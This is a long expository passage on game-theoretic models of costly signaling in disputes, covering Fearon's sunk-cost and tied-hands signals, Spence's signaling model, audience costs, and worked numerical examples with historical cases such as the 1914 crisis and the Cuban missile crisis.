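# Tying hands and sinking costs: credible signals between bargaining agents

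## Why a threat needs a cost to be believed

A costly signal is an act in which a party gives something up, or risks losing something, so that others will believe a claim they cannot check. Economists use the idea to explain hiring, and political scientists use it to explain how governments behave in a crisis. In a dispute, the claim is usually about resolve, which is a party's willingness to fight rather than concede when challenged. For example, a union warns that its members will strike, or a government declares that it will defend an ally. The party making the threat knows better than its opponent whether it would carry the threat out, and it often wants to be believed even if it would not.

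Much of the theory concerns war, but "war" in the models stands for any costly breakdown of bargaining, such as a strike, a lawsuit, or a joint task that halts because the partners cannot agree on who gets what. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) noted that his analysis parallels legal scholars' work on why some cases go to trial when both parties would save money by settling.

### The settlement that both sides miss

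Fearon began with the puzzle of why parties fight at all. Fighting destroys things of value, so two parties who foresee the outcome of a fight should be able to agree on something close to it instead. In his example, A and B can either agree on how to split a $100 prize or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole prize, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side. Neither should accept less than $30, and any split that gives A more than $30 and less than $70 leaves both better off than fighting. The width of this range, $40, equals the combined cost of the fight.

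If A wins with probability *p*, and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, both prefer any share for A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This result needs only mild assumptions: neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, there is a true probability of winning (even if the sides disagree about it), and either the prize is divisible or one side can compensate the other with money or on another issue.

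Fearon found two explanations for fighting convincing. The first is a commitment problem, in which the parties can see a good deal but at least one of them would have reason to break it later. The second is private information, which one party has and the other lacks, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. He also allowed, with less conviction, that some prizes cannot be split. Costly signals of resolve address the problem of private information. But a government that is certain of its rival's resolve may still attack because it expects the rival to grow stronger and break the agreement.

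A small change to the example shows how private information can lead to a fight. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B must accept or fight. Fighting still costs A $20, but it costs B either $20 or $5, and only B knows which. A high-cost B expects $30 from a fight, so it will let A take up to $70. A low-cost B expects $45, so it will let A take no more than $55. A can therefore demand $55 safely, or demand $70 and face a fight, worth $30 to A, if B's cost is low. If A puts the chance of a high-cost B at 75 per cent, demanding $70 is worth 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = $60 on average, which is more than $55. So it is rational for A to accept a one-in-four chance of a fight that a demand of $55 would have avoided.

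Fearon proved more generally that when A cannot learn B's cost, and A's own cost is not too large, A's best demand usually carries some risk of war. This can be true even when the two sides agree on their chances of winning, as they do in the example, where both think the odds are even.

### Why saying so is not enough

Asking B about its cost does not help A. Suppose A would lower its demand from $70 to $55 if B said "my cost is only $5". A high-cost B would then say it too, because doing so would raise its share from $30 to $45. A can foresee this, so A learns nothing from the statement and still demands $70. Such a statement is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and nothing to break. In Fearon's model, as long as A does not choose among demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change.

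The sincere party suffers here as well as the bluffer. A low-cost B has good reason to want A to know the truth before they both lose money, but it can't convince A with words alone, because a B that would concede would gain just as much from saying the same thing.

Fearon's historical case is the July crisis of 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning proved accurate, but it made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Jagow, had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia would talk this way whether or not it meant to fight.

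States can also misrepresent their resolve by understating it. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, played down how firmly Germany stood behind Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a sharper warning until 29 July, when it had already become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

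Cheap talk can be useful in some settings. Fearon pointed to models in which costless words help parties show that they are willing to negotiate seriously. He also allowed that a party which expects many similar disputes may keep its word to protect its reputation. But the risk to its reputation makes lying costly, so the talk is no longer cheap in the sense used here.

### Which costs can separate the bluffer from the resolved

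Not every expensive gesture makes a threat believable, and the reason comes from labour economics. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. In its example, the less productive workers each produce 1 unit of value and the more productive workers each produce 2. Anyone can acquire education, but a level *y* of it costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker only *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money. Education adds nothing to what a worker produces in this example.

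Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a level *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is worse than the wage of 1 if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is better than 1 as long as *y*\* is below 2. So any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's belief that educated workers produce more turns out to be correct. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable pattern in which the two types act differently and the observer can tell them apart. A threshold of 1.9 sorts no better than one of 1.1, but it leaves the productive workers with less.

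If education had cost both groups the same, both would have made the same choice and the employer would have learned nothing. Spence therefore requires that the signal cost less for senders with more of the hidden quality. In disputes, senders can also differ in how much they gain from being believed, so a slightly broader condition is more useful. The signal must be less worthwhile for a sender who wants to mimic than for one who is telling the truth. Fearon's requirement for threats is essentially the same, that a sender with less resolve must have a reason not to send the signal.

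The $100 example shows how a real expense can fail this test. Suppose B burns $10 before A makes its demand, and A takes this as proof of a low cost and asks for $55 instead of $70. The high-cost B gains $15 from being believed, so it would burn the $10. The low-cost B would not, because it gets $45 whether it accepts the $55 demand or fights the $70 one. Burning money proves resolve only where the resolved party has more to gain from being believed, for instance because it values the prize more.

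### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a sender to attach a cost to its claim. The sender pays for a sunk-cost signal at once, as with a non-refundable fee, and the payment doesn't change how attractive fighting is relative to conceding. A tied-hands signal costs the sender nothing unless someone challenges the sender and the sender then backs down. An everyday example is a forfeitable bond, which is money that a third party holds and keeps if the sender breaks its word.

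Imagine two clubs that want the same hall on Saturday evenings. If neither gives way, they go to a hearing that costs each of them 60 and that each has an even chance of winning. One club's interest in the hall is private information. If it is keen, the hall is worth 200 to it, and a hearing is worth 0.5 × 200 − 60 = 40, so it would fight. If it is lukewarm, the hall is worth 40, a hearing is worth −40, and it would withdraw. The club can pay a non-refundable fee of 50 to register its interest, which brings it no advantage at the hearing. Or it can leave a bond of 30 with the hall's treasurer, who keeps the money if the rival contests the booking and the club then withdraws. Once the rival has contested, the club's payoffs are these:

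| | No signal | After the fee | After posting the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen club goes to the hearing | 40 | −10 | 40 |
| Keen club withdraws | 0 | −50 | −30 |
| Lukewarm club goes to the hearing | −40 | −90 | −40 |
| Lukewarm club withdraws | 0 | −50 | −30 |

The fee lowers every figure by 50, so it doesn't change what either club would do next. It works as a signal because only a keen club could gain by paying it. Even if the fee made the rival give up immediately, a lukewarm club would pay 50 for something it values at 40, while a keen club would come out 150 ahead. A rival that sees the fee paid can therefore infer that the club is keen.

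The bond lowers a club's payoff from withdrawing without changing its payoff from the hearing. A keen club never planned to withdraw, so it expects to get its 30 back whatever the rival does, but a lukewarm club loses the 30 each time a rival calls its bluff. Unlike the fee, the bond also weakens the lukewarm club's incentive to withdraw, from 40 to 10. If the bond were above 40, the club would go to the hearing over a hall it hardly wants.

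Fearon's leading example of tied hands is the audience cost, the penalty that onlookers, especially a leader's own public, impose when the leader makes a threat and then backs down. His example of a sunk cost is the expense of mobilizing troops. In his models' equilibria, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He presented the two as ideal types and conceded that there are "few examples of the pure case" of sinking costs, as Quek (2020) recounts in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Mobilizing troops costs money, for example, but doing it publicly also makes it embarrassing for a government to retreat.

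### Where the distinction came from

The practice is far older than the theory. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, describes how Greek city-states swore oaths to one another and, during the Peloponnesian Wars, exchanged hostages whom the other side would kill if the peace agreement failed. The modern account starts with the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he thought of the idea of commitment in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book on game theory, then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations watching people use it.

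*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet, which is in effect a forfeitable bond, makes his claim true, and he only needs to show it to the seller.

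Schelling also saw the weak points. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. And if the seller has meanwhile bound himself to a price of $19,000, there is no sale.

Schelling was more interested in changing what a party would do than in revealing what it would have done anyway. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, took up the observer's side of the problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He separated signals, which anyone can send at little cost, from indices, which are too costly to fake or too closely tied to the actor's nature. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* treats this distinction as the forerunner of the one scholars now draw between cheap talk and costly signals. Spence borrowed Jervis's two terms in 1973 but used them differently. In Spence's paper, an index is a trait the applicant cannot alter, such as age, and a signal is one the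 applicant can alter at a cost.

In 1976 Spence contrasted two kinds of signal that a seller might use. "Exogenously costly signaling" has a cost that does not depend on how the buyer responds. A "contingent contract", such as a guarantee, sets terms that depend on the quality the buyer later observes. Quek traces Fearon's two mechanisms to this pair.

The tied-hands mechanism reached international relations first. Fearon's (1994) *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader decides from moment to moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Audience costs grow as the public confrontation continues. Because backing down becomes steadily more damaging, a leader who stays in reveals something about his willingness to fight. The 1997 article then compared this mechanism with sunk costs.

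Reiter disputes that governments behave this way. He argues that states and their leaders avoid tying their hands because a government that cannot back out may be dragged into the wrong war, and that they prefer flexible commitments even when binding ones would be more believable. His objection concerns how often governments bind themselves, so it does not refute Schelling's logic. In a sense it relies on that logic, because leaders would have no reason to fear a commitment that did not really bind them.

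## Calculating what each kind of signal does

Fearon's 1997 article puts both signals into the same small game, so any difference between the outcomes comes from the kind of cost. A defender (the sender) holds a prize that a challenger (the receiver) wants to take. Each side knows how much it values the prize, but knows only the probabilities of the other side's possible values. Both know each side's cost of fighting and chance of winning.

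### The moves and the payoffs

Quek restates the game in three moves. The defender picks a signal of size *m*, which may be zero. The challenger sees the signal and either leaves the prize alone, which ends the game, or challenges. If challenged, the defender either concedes the prize or fights for it and wins with probability *p*.

Let *v*<sub>D</sub> and *v*<sub>C</sub> stand for what the prize is worth to the defender and the challenger, and *c*<sub>D</sub> and *c*<sub>C</sub> for what a fight costs them. The payoffs are:

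| Outcome | Defender, sunk cost | Defender, tied hands | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | *v*<sub>D</sub> − *m* | *v*<sub>D</sub> | 0 |
| Challenge, defender concedes | −*m* | −*m* | *v*<sub>C</sub> |
| Challenge, defender fights | *pv*<sub>D</sub> − *c*<sub>D</sub> − *m* | *pv*<sub>D</sub> − *c*<sub>D</sub> | (1 − *p*)*v*<sub>C</sub> − *c*<sub>C</sub> |

We solve the game backward from the last move. A defender that has sunk *m* compares its payoff from fighting, *pv*<sub>D</sub> − *c*<sub>D</sub> − *m*, with its payoff from conceding, −*m*. The *m* cancels, so the defender fights if *v*<sub>D</sub> is at least *c*<sub>D</sub>/*p*, just as it would without the signal. A defender that has tied its hands compares *pv*<sub>D</sub> − *c*<sub>D</sub> with −*m*, so it fights if *v*<sub>D</sub> is at least (*c*<sub>D</sub> − *m*)/*p*. The penalty therefore leads some defenders to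 fight when they would otherwise have conceded.

The challenger also has a threshold. If it is sure that the defender will fight, it gains from a challenge only when *v*<sub>C</sub> is above *c*<sub>C</sub>/(1 − *p*). If it puts the chance of a fight at π, the threshold is π*c*<sub>C</sub>/(1 − π*p*), which is lower because the defender may hand over the prize. A signal helps the defender by raising π, which raises the threshold, so fewer challengers have enough at stake to act.

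### Why bluffers drop out

When defenders tie their hands, only bluffers expect to incur the penalty, because some challengers value the prize enough to fight for it and will call any bluff. The bond in the example of the two clubs works the same way. Resolved defenders can therefore raise the penalty, without harming themselves, until no bluffer wants to copy them.

A sunk cost differs because resolved defenders pay it every time, so they want the smallest cost that deters bluffers. Let *q* be the chance that the challenger stays out once it believes the defender will fight. If the challenger believes a bluffer, the bluffer keeps the prize with probability *q* and otherwise concedes, so its expected gain is at most *qv*<sub>D</sub>. Every bluffer has a *v*<sub>D</sub> below *c*<sub>D</sub>/*p*, so a sunk cost of *q* × *c*<sub>D</sub>/*p* is just enough to deter them all.

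The defender can choose any size of signal, but in the sunk-cost equilibrium it sends either one particular size or none at all. Slantchev explains in *Military Threats* that the challenger only needs to know whether the defender would fight, not exactly how much it values the prize. A larger signal than this requires is wasteful, and a smaller one leaves the challenger in doubt and more likely to act. With tied hands, any penalty above a certain minimum works equally well, because nobody ends up incurring it.

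The result that senders don't bluff depends on their being able to choose the size of the cost. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, works through a case where the cost is fixed. The sender gets 10 from winning, −10 from conceding and 0 from leaving things alone. The sender is either tough or weak, and the receiver is known to be weak. If making the threat costs a weak sender 11, it never threatens, because even a certain win would leave it at −1. The receiver then believes every threat, and there is no war.

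If the threat costs a weak sender only 7, a win leaves it with 3, so it will sometimes bluff. Tough senders cannot raise the cost to prevent this. Even so, the cost makes war less than a third as likely as it would be if threats cost nothing. A receiver that doubts the sender's toughness enough to resist at all would then have to resist half of all threats to limit bluffing, but at a cost of 7 it needs to resist only 15 per cent.

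Real signals may not fit either pure case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing is possible again when a single act, such as mobilizing troops, both sinks costs and ties hands. Fearon treated the absence of bluffing as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but does not hold in every historical case. Slantchev describes Hitler's move into the Rhineland in 1936 as a bluff that worked, in which France did not resist and Hitler would not have fought if it had.

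### A worked example

Suppose that the prize is worth anything from 0 to 1 to each side, with every value equally likely. Each side has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting costs the defender 0.2 and the challenger 0.3. A defender will fight even without a penalty for backing down if its value is above 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which is true of 60 per cent of defenders. A challenger that expects a fight will challenge only if its value is above 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so *q* is 0.6.

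If nobody signals, the challenger puts the chance that the defender would fight at 60 per cent. Its threshold is 0.6 × 0.3/(1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.257, so it challenges about 74 per cent of the time. A challenge leads to war whenever the defender is resolved, so war occurs in 0.743 × 0.6, or about 45 per cent, of cases.

A sunk-cost signal must cost 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and only defenders with values above 0.4 send it. A challenger that sees the signal expects a fight and challenges only if its own value is above 0.6, so war occurs in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 per cent of cases. A challenger that sees no signal knows the defender will concede, so it always challenges and takes the prize without a fight.

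With tied hands, a defender that signals and means to fight keeps the prize without a fight 60 per cent of the time and fights 40 per cent of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.6*v*<sub>D</sub> + 0.4(0.5*v*<sub>D</sub> − 0.2) = 0.8*v*<sub>D</sub> − 0.08. This is positive for any value above 0.1, so 90 per cent of defenders signal. A defender with a value of 0.1 expects 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.15 from fighting, so the penalty for backing down must be at least 0.15 to make it fight. War occurs in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent of cases.

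Averaging over all the possible values gives these results:

| | No signal | Sunk cost of 0.24 | Penalty of 0.15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders that signal | none | 60% | 90% |
| Cases that end in war | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| Defender's mean payoff | 0.195 | 0.144 | 0.324 |
| Challenger's mean payoff | 0.193 | 0.224 | 0.086 |
| Total (before rounding the parts) | 0.389 | 0.368 | 0.410 |
| Mean loss from fighting | 0.223 | 0.120 | 0.180 |
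| Mean loss from paying for signals | 0 | 0.144 | 0 |

After either kind of signal, the challenger is certain that the defender will fight, and it challenges 40 per cent of the time. The difference in the risk of war therefore comes entirely from how many defenders signal. Slantchev shows that this is true of the model generally. A resolved defender loses nothing by tying its hands, so more defenders are willing to do it, and more of them face a challenger that is also willing to fight.

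For the same reason, tying hands gives the defender a better average payoff than sinking costs. Every defender above 0.4 gains exactly the 0.24 it no longer has to pay, and those between 0.1 and 0.4 get something instead of nothing. Much of this gain comes from the challenger, which takes the prize unopposed in 40 per cent of cases with sunk costs but only 10 per cent with tied hands.

War is least frequent in the sunk-cost column, but the total payoff is also lowest. A war reduces the two sides' combined payoff by 0.5, so cutting the war rate from 45 to 24 per cent saves about 0.10 per dispute. To achieve this, however, 60 per cent of defenders give up 0.24 each, or 0.144 per dispute. Whether that amount is lost overall depends on where it goes. If the defenders paid it as a fee to an outsider who could make full use of it, the outsider would gain 0.144 and the total for all three would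 be 0.512, the highest of all the totals.

Even resolved defenders do not benefit from the sunk-cost signal here. A defender with a value of 0.7 expects 0.29 if nobody signals and 0.24 in the sunk-cost equilibrium. Only a defender at the top of the range does equally well in both, with 0.48. Resolved defenders still send the signal because in that equilibrium the challenger takes silence as a sign that they will concede. Slantchev's claim that the ability to burn money helps strong defenders therefore need not hold when even the most resolved defender has only moderately more at stake than the rest.

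### How a commitment can cause the war it was meant to prevent

A third of the wars in the tied-hands column involve defenders with values between 0.1 and 0.4, who would have conceded if they had not tied their hands. Take a defender that values the prize at 0.2. A fight is worth 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1 to it, so without a penalty it would rather concede and get 0. Tying its hands gives it a 60 per cent chance of keeping the prize and a 40 per cent chance of a fight. The expected value is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is better than conceding. But if the challenge comes, the defender is in lock-in, meaning that its penalty for backing down is so large that it fights a war it would have conceded the prize to avoid.

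When this happens, the challenger knows that the defender will fight and challenges anyway, because it values the prize at more than 0.6. The defender, however, commits itself without knowing the challenger's resolve, because the challenger has no chance to signal it first. When both sides have private information, a believable signal from one side removes only the uncertainty about that side.

Slantchev's account of the border dispute between India and China is close to this pattern. By late 1959 the Indian prime minister, Nehru, had told Parliament and the public so firmly that the disputed land was India's that he could no longer negotiate over it. He also knew his army could not take it by force. The Chinese believed his commitment, gave up hope of talks and attacked in October 1962. The important difference from the model is that Nehru had committed himself to a position he lacked the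 means to defend.

Tying hands reduced the risk of war in the example from 45 to 36 per cent, but it raises the risk if a fight costs the defender 0.5 instead of 0.2. At that cost, no defender is willing to fight without a penalty, so every challenger takes the prize, there is no war, and the total payoff is 0.5. If the defender can tie its hands, every type above 0.25 does so, with a penalty of at least 0.375, and war breaks out in 30 per cent of cases. The defender's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.225 because it can now make a believable threat, but the total payoff for the two sides falls to 0.38.

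Slantchev treats burning a bridge, which removes the option of retreat altogether, as equivalent to tying hands in this respect.

### What the challenger makes of an unexpected signal

The sunk-cost column describes only one of the game's equilibria. Each equilibrium must specify what the challenger would believe after seeing a signal that no one sends in that equilibrium. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, is undefined when the evidence had a probability of zero. The theorist is therefore free to choose the belief, and an implausible choice can support an implausible equilibrium.

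For example, everyone might stay silent because the challenger would take any payment as a sign of weakness. In other equilibria, some defenders bluff. Suppose that all defenders above 0.2 pay for a signal, including those between 0.2 and 0.4, who are bluffing. Three quarters of those who pay would fight, so the challenger's threshold is 0.75 × 0.3/(1 − 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.36. A defender at 0.2 then has a 36 per cent chance of keeping the prize, so a signal costing 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072 leaves it indifferent between paying and staying silent.

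Slantchev found a slip in the proof in Fearon's article that affects recalculations of these equilibria. The formula for the size of the signal assumes that the least resolved defender to send it would fight if challenged, but in the equilibria with bluffing that defender would concede. Here, the faulty formula would give a signal of 0.008 instead of 0.072. Both formulas give the same result when there is no bluffing, so the main result stands.

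Fearon narrowed the choice of equilibria with the Intuitive Criterion, a test that the economists Cho and Kreps published in 1987. Under this test, the receiver of an unexpected signal should rule out any senders who would do no better by sending it than they already do, even with the most favourable response the receiver could sensibly give. If some of the remaining senders would then want to send the signal, the equilibrium fails the test.

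If a defender unexpectedly pays 0.2 in the equilibrium where everyone is silent, the best response it can hope for is that only challengers with values above 0.6 act. A defender with a value of 0.4 would then get 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.04, less than the 0.10 it gets by staying silent, so it would not pay. A defender at the top of the range would get 0.52, more than the 0.48 it gets by staying silent. The break-even value is about 0.77, and every defender above it is willing to fight. The challenger should therefore believe the signal, and these defenders should send it, so the silent equilibrium fails.

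Slantchev's version of the argument reaches a weaker conclusion. Slantchev considers a payment so large that no unresolved defender could profit from it, which in this example is 0.24. The equilibria with bluffing fail only if the most resolved defender would gain by paying that much, so Slantchev makes a sufficiently high top valuation a condition for the sunk-cost result to be unique. If valuations have no upper limit, some defender always has enough at stake to meet this condition. In the example the condition fails, because a defender with the top valuation gets 0.48 whether it stays silent or pays 0.24, and so the silent equilibrium survives.

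So the figures for the sunk-cost signal depend on the challenger being able to work out who would have had a reason to pay. Slantchev does not claim that real decision-makers learn this way, only that any replacement for Bayes' rule would still have to account for each side knowing that the other is drawing conclusions from its behaviour.

The result for tied hands does not depend on these beliefs. If the penalty for conceding is above 0.2, even a defender that places no value on the prize would rather fight, at a cost of 0.2, than concede and incur the penalty. The challenger must therefore expect a fight, whatever it believes about the defender's private value. A defender that would otherwise stay silent can always send this signal, which is why Slantchev describes the equilibrium as essentially unique.

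### Whether the sender can make the penalty large enough

All this assumes that the defender can create any penalty it wants. In the example, the minimum penalty is 0.15, three quarters of what a fight would cost the defender. The ratio was the same when the cost of a fight rose to 0.5 and the minimum rose to 0.375. For a government, the political damage from backing down must therefore be of the same order as the damage from a war. Slantchev calls the assumption "heroic" when the penalty is something as vague as national honour and the alternative is the destruction of war.

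Bluffing returns if the penalty has a ceiling below the minimum. The figures below come from solving the example again on the assumption that defenders who signal use the largest penalty available:

| Largest possible penalty | Defenders that signal | Bluffers among them | Cases that end in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92% | 24% | 44% |
| 0.10 | 89% | 11% | 41% |
| 0.15 or more | 90% | none | 36% |

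A penalty of 0.05 hardly changes the risk of war, which is 45 per cent with no signal. It deters the least interested defenders from signalling and makes a few others willing to fight. But almost a quarter of the signals are still bluffs, so the challenger tests them 63 per cent of the time.

Real penalties have to be measured to know whether they reach the required size. An experiment can show that the public punishes leaders for backing down without showing whether the punishment outweighs the political cost of fighting. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager (2024) criticizes earlier work on these grounds and uses two large survey experiments to compare the two costs directly.

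Leaders sometimes back down despite heavy penalties for doing so. In 1494 Piero de' Medici, the ruler of Florence, opposed letting the French army cross Tuscany. When he found himself almost alone, he went to the French king and gave in to all his demands. The Florentines banished his family and plundered its property. That was a severe audience cost, but facing the French army was a worse prospect. Slantchev also cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who judged that President Kennedy would probably have backed down in the Cuban missile crisis if that had been the only way to avoid war, whatever the damage at home.

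The model also assumes that the penalty falls only on a defender that concedes. Slantchev cites Chiozza and Goemans's finding that leaders who lose office after a defeat in war suffer a much worse fate than those who lose it without fighting. If the penalty *m* also applies when the defender fights and loses, the defender's threshold falls only to *c*<sub>D</sub>/*p* − *m*, instead of (*c*<sub>D</sub> − *m*)/*p*. At even odds, the penalty then does half as much to make the threat believable. In the example, with *m* at 0.15, the threshold is 0.25 instead of 0.1.

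A public can even punish a leader for making a threat in the first place. In the autumn of 1990, polls showed that most Americans opposed President Bush's decision to double the forces facing Iraq in Saudi Arabia. He responded by offering direct talks, and Saddam Hussein took the offer as a sign that the United States would not fight.

Finally, the challenger in the model sees the penalty *m* exactly. Slantchev notes that the theory does not explain how a leader creates a penalty of a given size or shows the other side how large it is. In the example, a defender with a value of 0.2 that faces a penalty of 0.15 will fight, because it loses only 0.1 by fighting. If the challenger thinks the penalty is only 0.05, it will expect the same defender to concede. Such underestimates lead to more challenges, and so to more wars with defenders who cannot back down.

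## Breaking a real signal into its cost components

In the calculations so far, each signal had a single kind of cost, but real signals usually have several. Sending troops to a border, for example, costs money, makes retreat embarrassing, and improves the sender's chances in a battle. To judge how much the signal proves, a receiver has to look at each effect separately, because a bluffer may be able to avoid some costs and not others.

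### Two questions to ask about each cost

Quek classifies signaling costs by when the sender pays them and whether the amount depends on the sender following through. Sunk costs are immediate and unconditional, while tied-hands costs are later and conditional, which leaves two other combinations. An installment cost is promised now and paid later, whatever the sender does. A reducible cost is paid now, but the sender recovers some or all of it by carrying out the threat.

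A simple way to apply the scheme is to work out the sender's final bill for each way the dispute can end. For a cost of 10, leaving aside the cost of the fight itself, the bills are:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Nobody challenges | Sender fights | Sender concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Installment | later | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reducible (fully recoverable) | now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
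| Tied hands | later | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An analyst can classify a real signal by listing everything the sender gives up or puts at risk and filling in a row for each item. How an item is classified depends on the date. When the United States announces that it will build a base abroad, the construction is an installment cost, and it becomes a sunk cost only as the work goes ahead.

The "nobody challenges" column settles many doubtful cases. Apart from any lost interest, the bond that the club left with the treasurer ties the club's hands, because the club gets the money back even if no rival appears. The bond resembles a reducible cost in that the club hands over the money at the start and may get it back, but a government that builds bomb shelters, which are a reducible cost, gets no refund if peace holds.

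### Costs that fall due later

Quek's example of an installment cost is the upkeep of an American nuclear base in an allied country. The United States can strike from a distance, so the weapons there would hardly change the outcome of a nuclear war. Much of their value as a signal therefore comes from their cost. Quek puts the total cost of the special facilities at existing airbases at $384 million and the upkeep of one base at about $260 million a year, so one base's upkeep exceeds the cost of all the facilities within two years. The installment cost also includes the continuing risk of an accident or of losing control of a weapon.

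The sender may never pay the future costs, which weakens the signal. Some of a base's future cost is unavoidable, because removing the weapons and staff would also be expensive. The government can choose to stop paying the rest.

In the example of the two clubs, suppose the club pays its fee of 50 in five installments of 10, and the rival gives up as soon as the first one arrives. A lukewarm club, which values the hall at 40, could then pay 10, secure the hall and stop paying, for a gain of 30. The fee would no longer separate the keen club from the lukewarm one, but a penalty of more than 30 for missed payments would fix this. Quek makes the general point that an installment cost may need a tied-hands cost to support it if the sender can stop paying.

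Even a sender certain to pay may care less about distant costs than immediate ones. If so, spreading a cost over many years deters fewer bluffers than demanding it at once. Quek's experiments suggest that observers discount such costs.

### Costs that a fight would repay

Some reducible costs are wartime expenses that the sender takes on early. A government that buys weapons now won't have to buy them when war comes. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed the bags. Other reducible costs make a fight less damaging, as when a government builds shelters or evacuates people who live near the border. The benefit can also be political, because a war may vindicate a government that raised an unpopular tax for defence. A reducible cost can have any of these effects without improving the sender's chance of winning.

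Suppose the sender pays *m* and recovers a share *r* of it by fighting. In the notation used earlier, fighting is worth *pv*<sub>D</sub> − *c*<sub>D</sub> − *m* + *rm* and conceding is worth −*m*, so the sender fights if *v*<sub>D</sub> is at least (*c*<sub>D</sub> − *rm*)/*p*. The recoverable part, *rm*, changes the sender's choice exactly as a penalty of that size for conceding would. Unlike a penalty, it costs the sender money even when the signal deters a challenge.

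The drawback of a reducible cost is that it makes fighting cheaper. In the earlier worked example, a fully recoverable cost of about 0.11 deters every bluffer, less than half the 0.24 that a sunk cost requires. About 82 per cent of defenders pay it, and war breaks out in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for sunk costs and 36 per cent for tied hands. The wars that sunk costs would have avoided involve defenders with values between 0.18 and 0.4, who would have conceded if they had not paid but now prefer to fight and recover the money.

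Quek suggested that reducible costs might raise the risk of war less than tying hands does, but expected this to depend on the details of the game. In this example the difference is small.

### The American measures in the Cuban crisis

On 22 October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and closer surveillance of the island. He also reinforced the American base at Guantánamo and evacuated the families of personnel there.

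Sending the ships was a sunk cost. Keeping them at sea was an installment cost, and Kennedy warned the public to expect "many months of sacrifice". He exposed himself to an audience cost by announcing the blockade in a broadcast. Moving the families was a reducible cost, because it caused disruption immediately but would have saved lives in a war. The extra troops at Guantánamo could also have affected who won a battle there, an effect that none of the four categories covers.

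This breakdown bears on a puzzle that Jervis raised in 1970 about why anyone would take some signals seriously. He observed that the blockade could have been a bluff, and that Kennedy's actions in the Berlin crisis of 1961 had been low-cost and had done little to improve the American military position. Quek answers that these signals contained costs that are easy to overlook. The Berlin measures, for example, included fallout shelters and a civil defence programme, which would have made a war less costly for the United States.

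The evidence from Moscow gives this some support. Shortly before the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement, his military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. But he also learned that American forces had moved to a higher state of alert and that an American journalist had told Soviet agents an intervention was imminent, so we can't tell from this evidence how much the report about hospitals influenced him.

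### Signals that change the odds of winning

Troops, unlike shelters, make the sender more likely to win. Slantchev argued in 2005 that mobilization therefore sinks costs and ties hands at the same time. The government pays for the troops whatever happens, and it becomes less willing to back down because they make war more attractive. An audience cost also discourages backing down, but does so by making retreat worse.

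Slantchev (2004) worked through the model with numbers in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, an earlier version of the article. One state holds a territory, and everyone knows how much that state values it. Only the claimant, the sender in this case, knows how much it values the territory itself. The holder decides how large a force to raise. The claimant either drops its claim or raises a force of its own, and the holder then gives up the territory or resists. If the holder resists, the claimant attacks or backs down.

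Let *h* be the size of the holder's force, *s* the size of the claimant's, and *c* the claimant's cost of fighting. If we ignore a tiny advantage that the examples give to the side under attack, the claimant wins with probability *s*/(*s* + *h*). It attacks if it values the territory at *c*(*s* + *h*)/*s* or more. The money it has already spent on troops is a sunk cost, so it isn't part of this threshold. But a larger *s* lowers the threshold by improving the claimant's odds of winning.

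In both of Slantchev's examples, the territory is worth 0.6 to the holder and anything from 0 to 1 to the claimant, and a fight costs the holder 0.2. In the first, a fight costs the claimant 0.35. The holder raises a small force of 0.07. Every claimant that values the territory above 0.33 raises a force of 0.33, and the holder gives way without a war. Claimants with values between 0.33 and 0.42, who make up 13 per cent of those that mobilize, are bluffing, since they would back down if the holder resisted. The holder does not resist, because the other 87 per cent would attack with a much larger army than the holder's.

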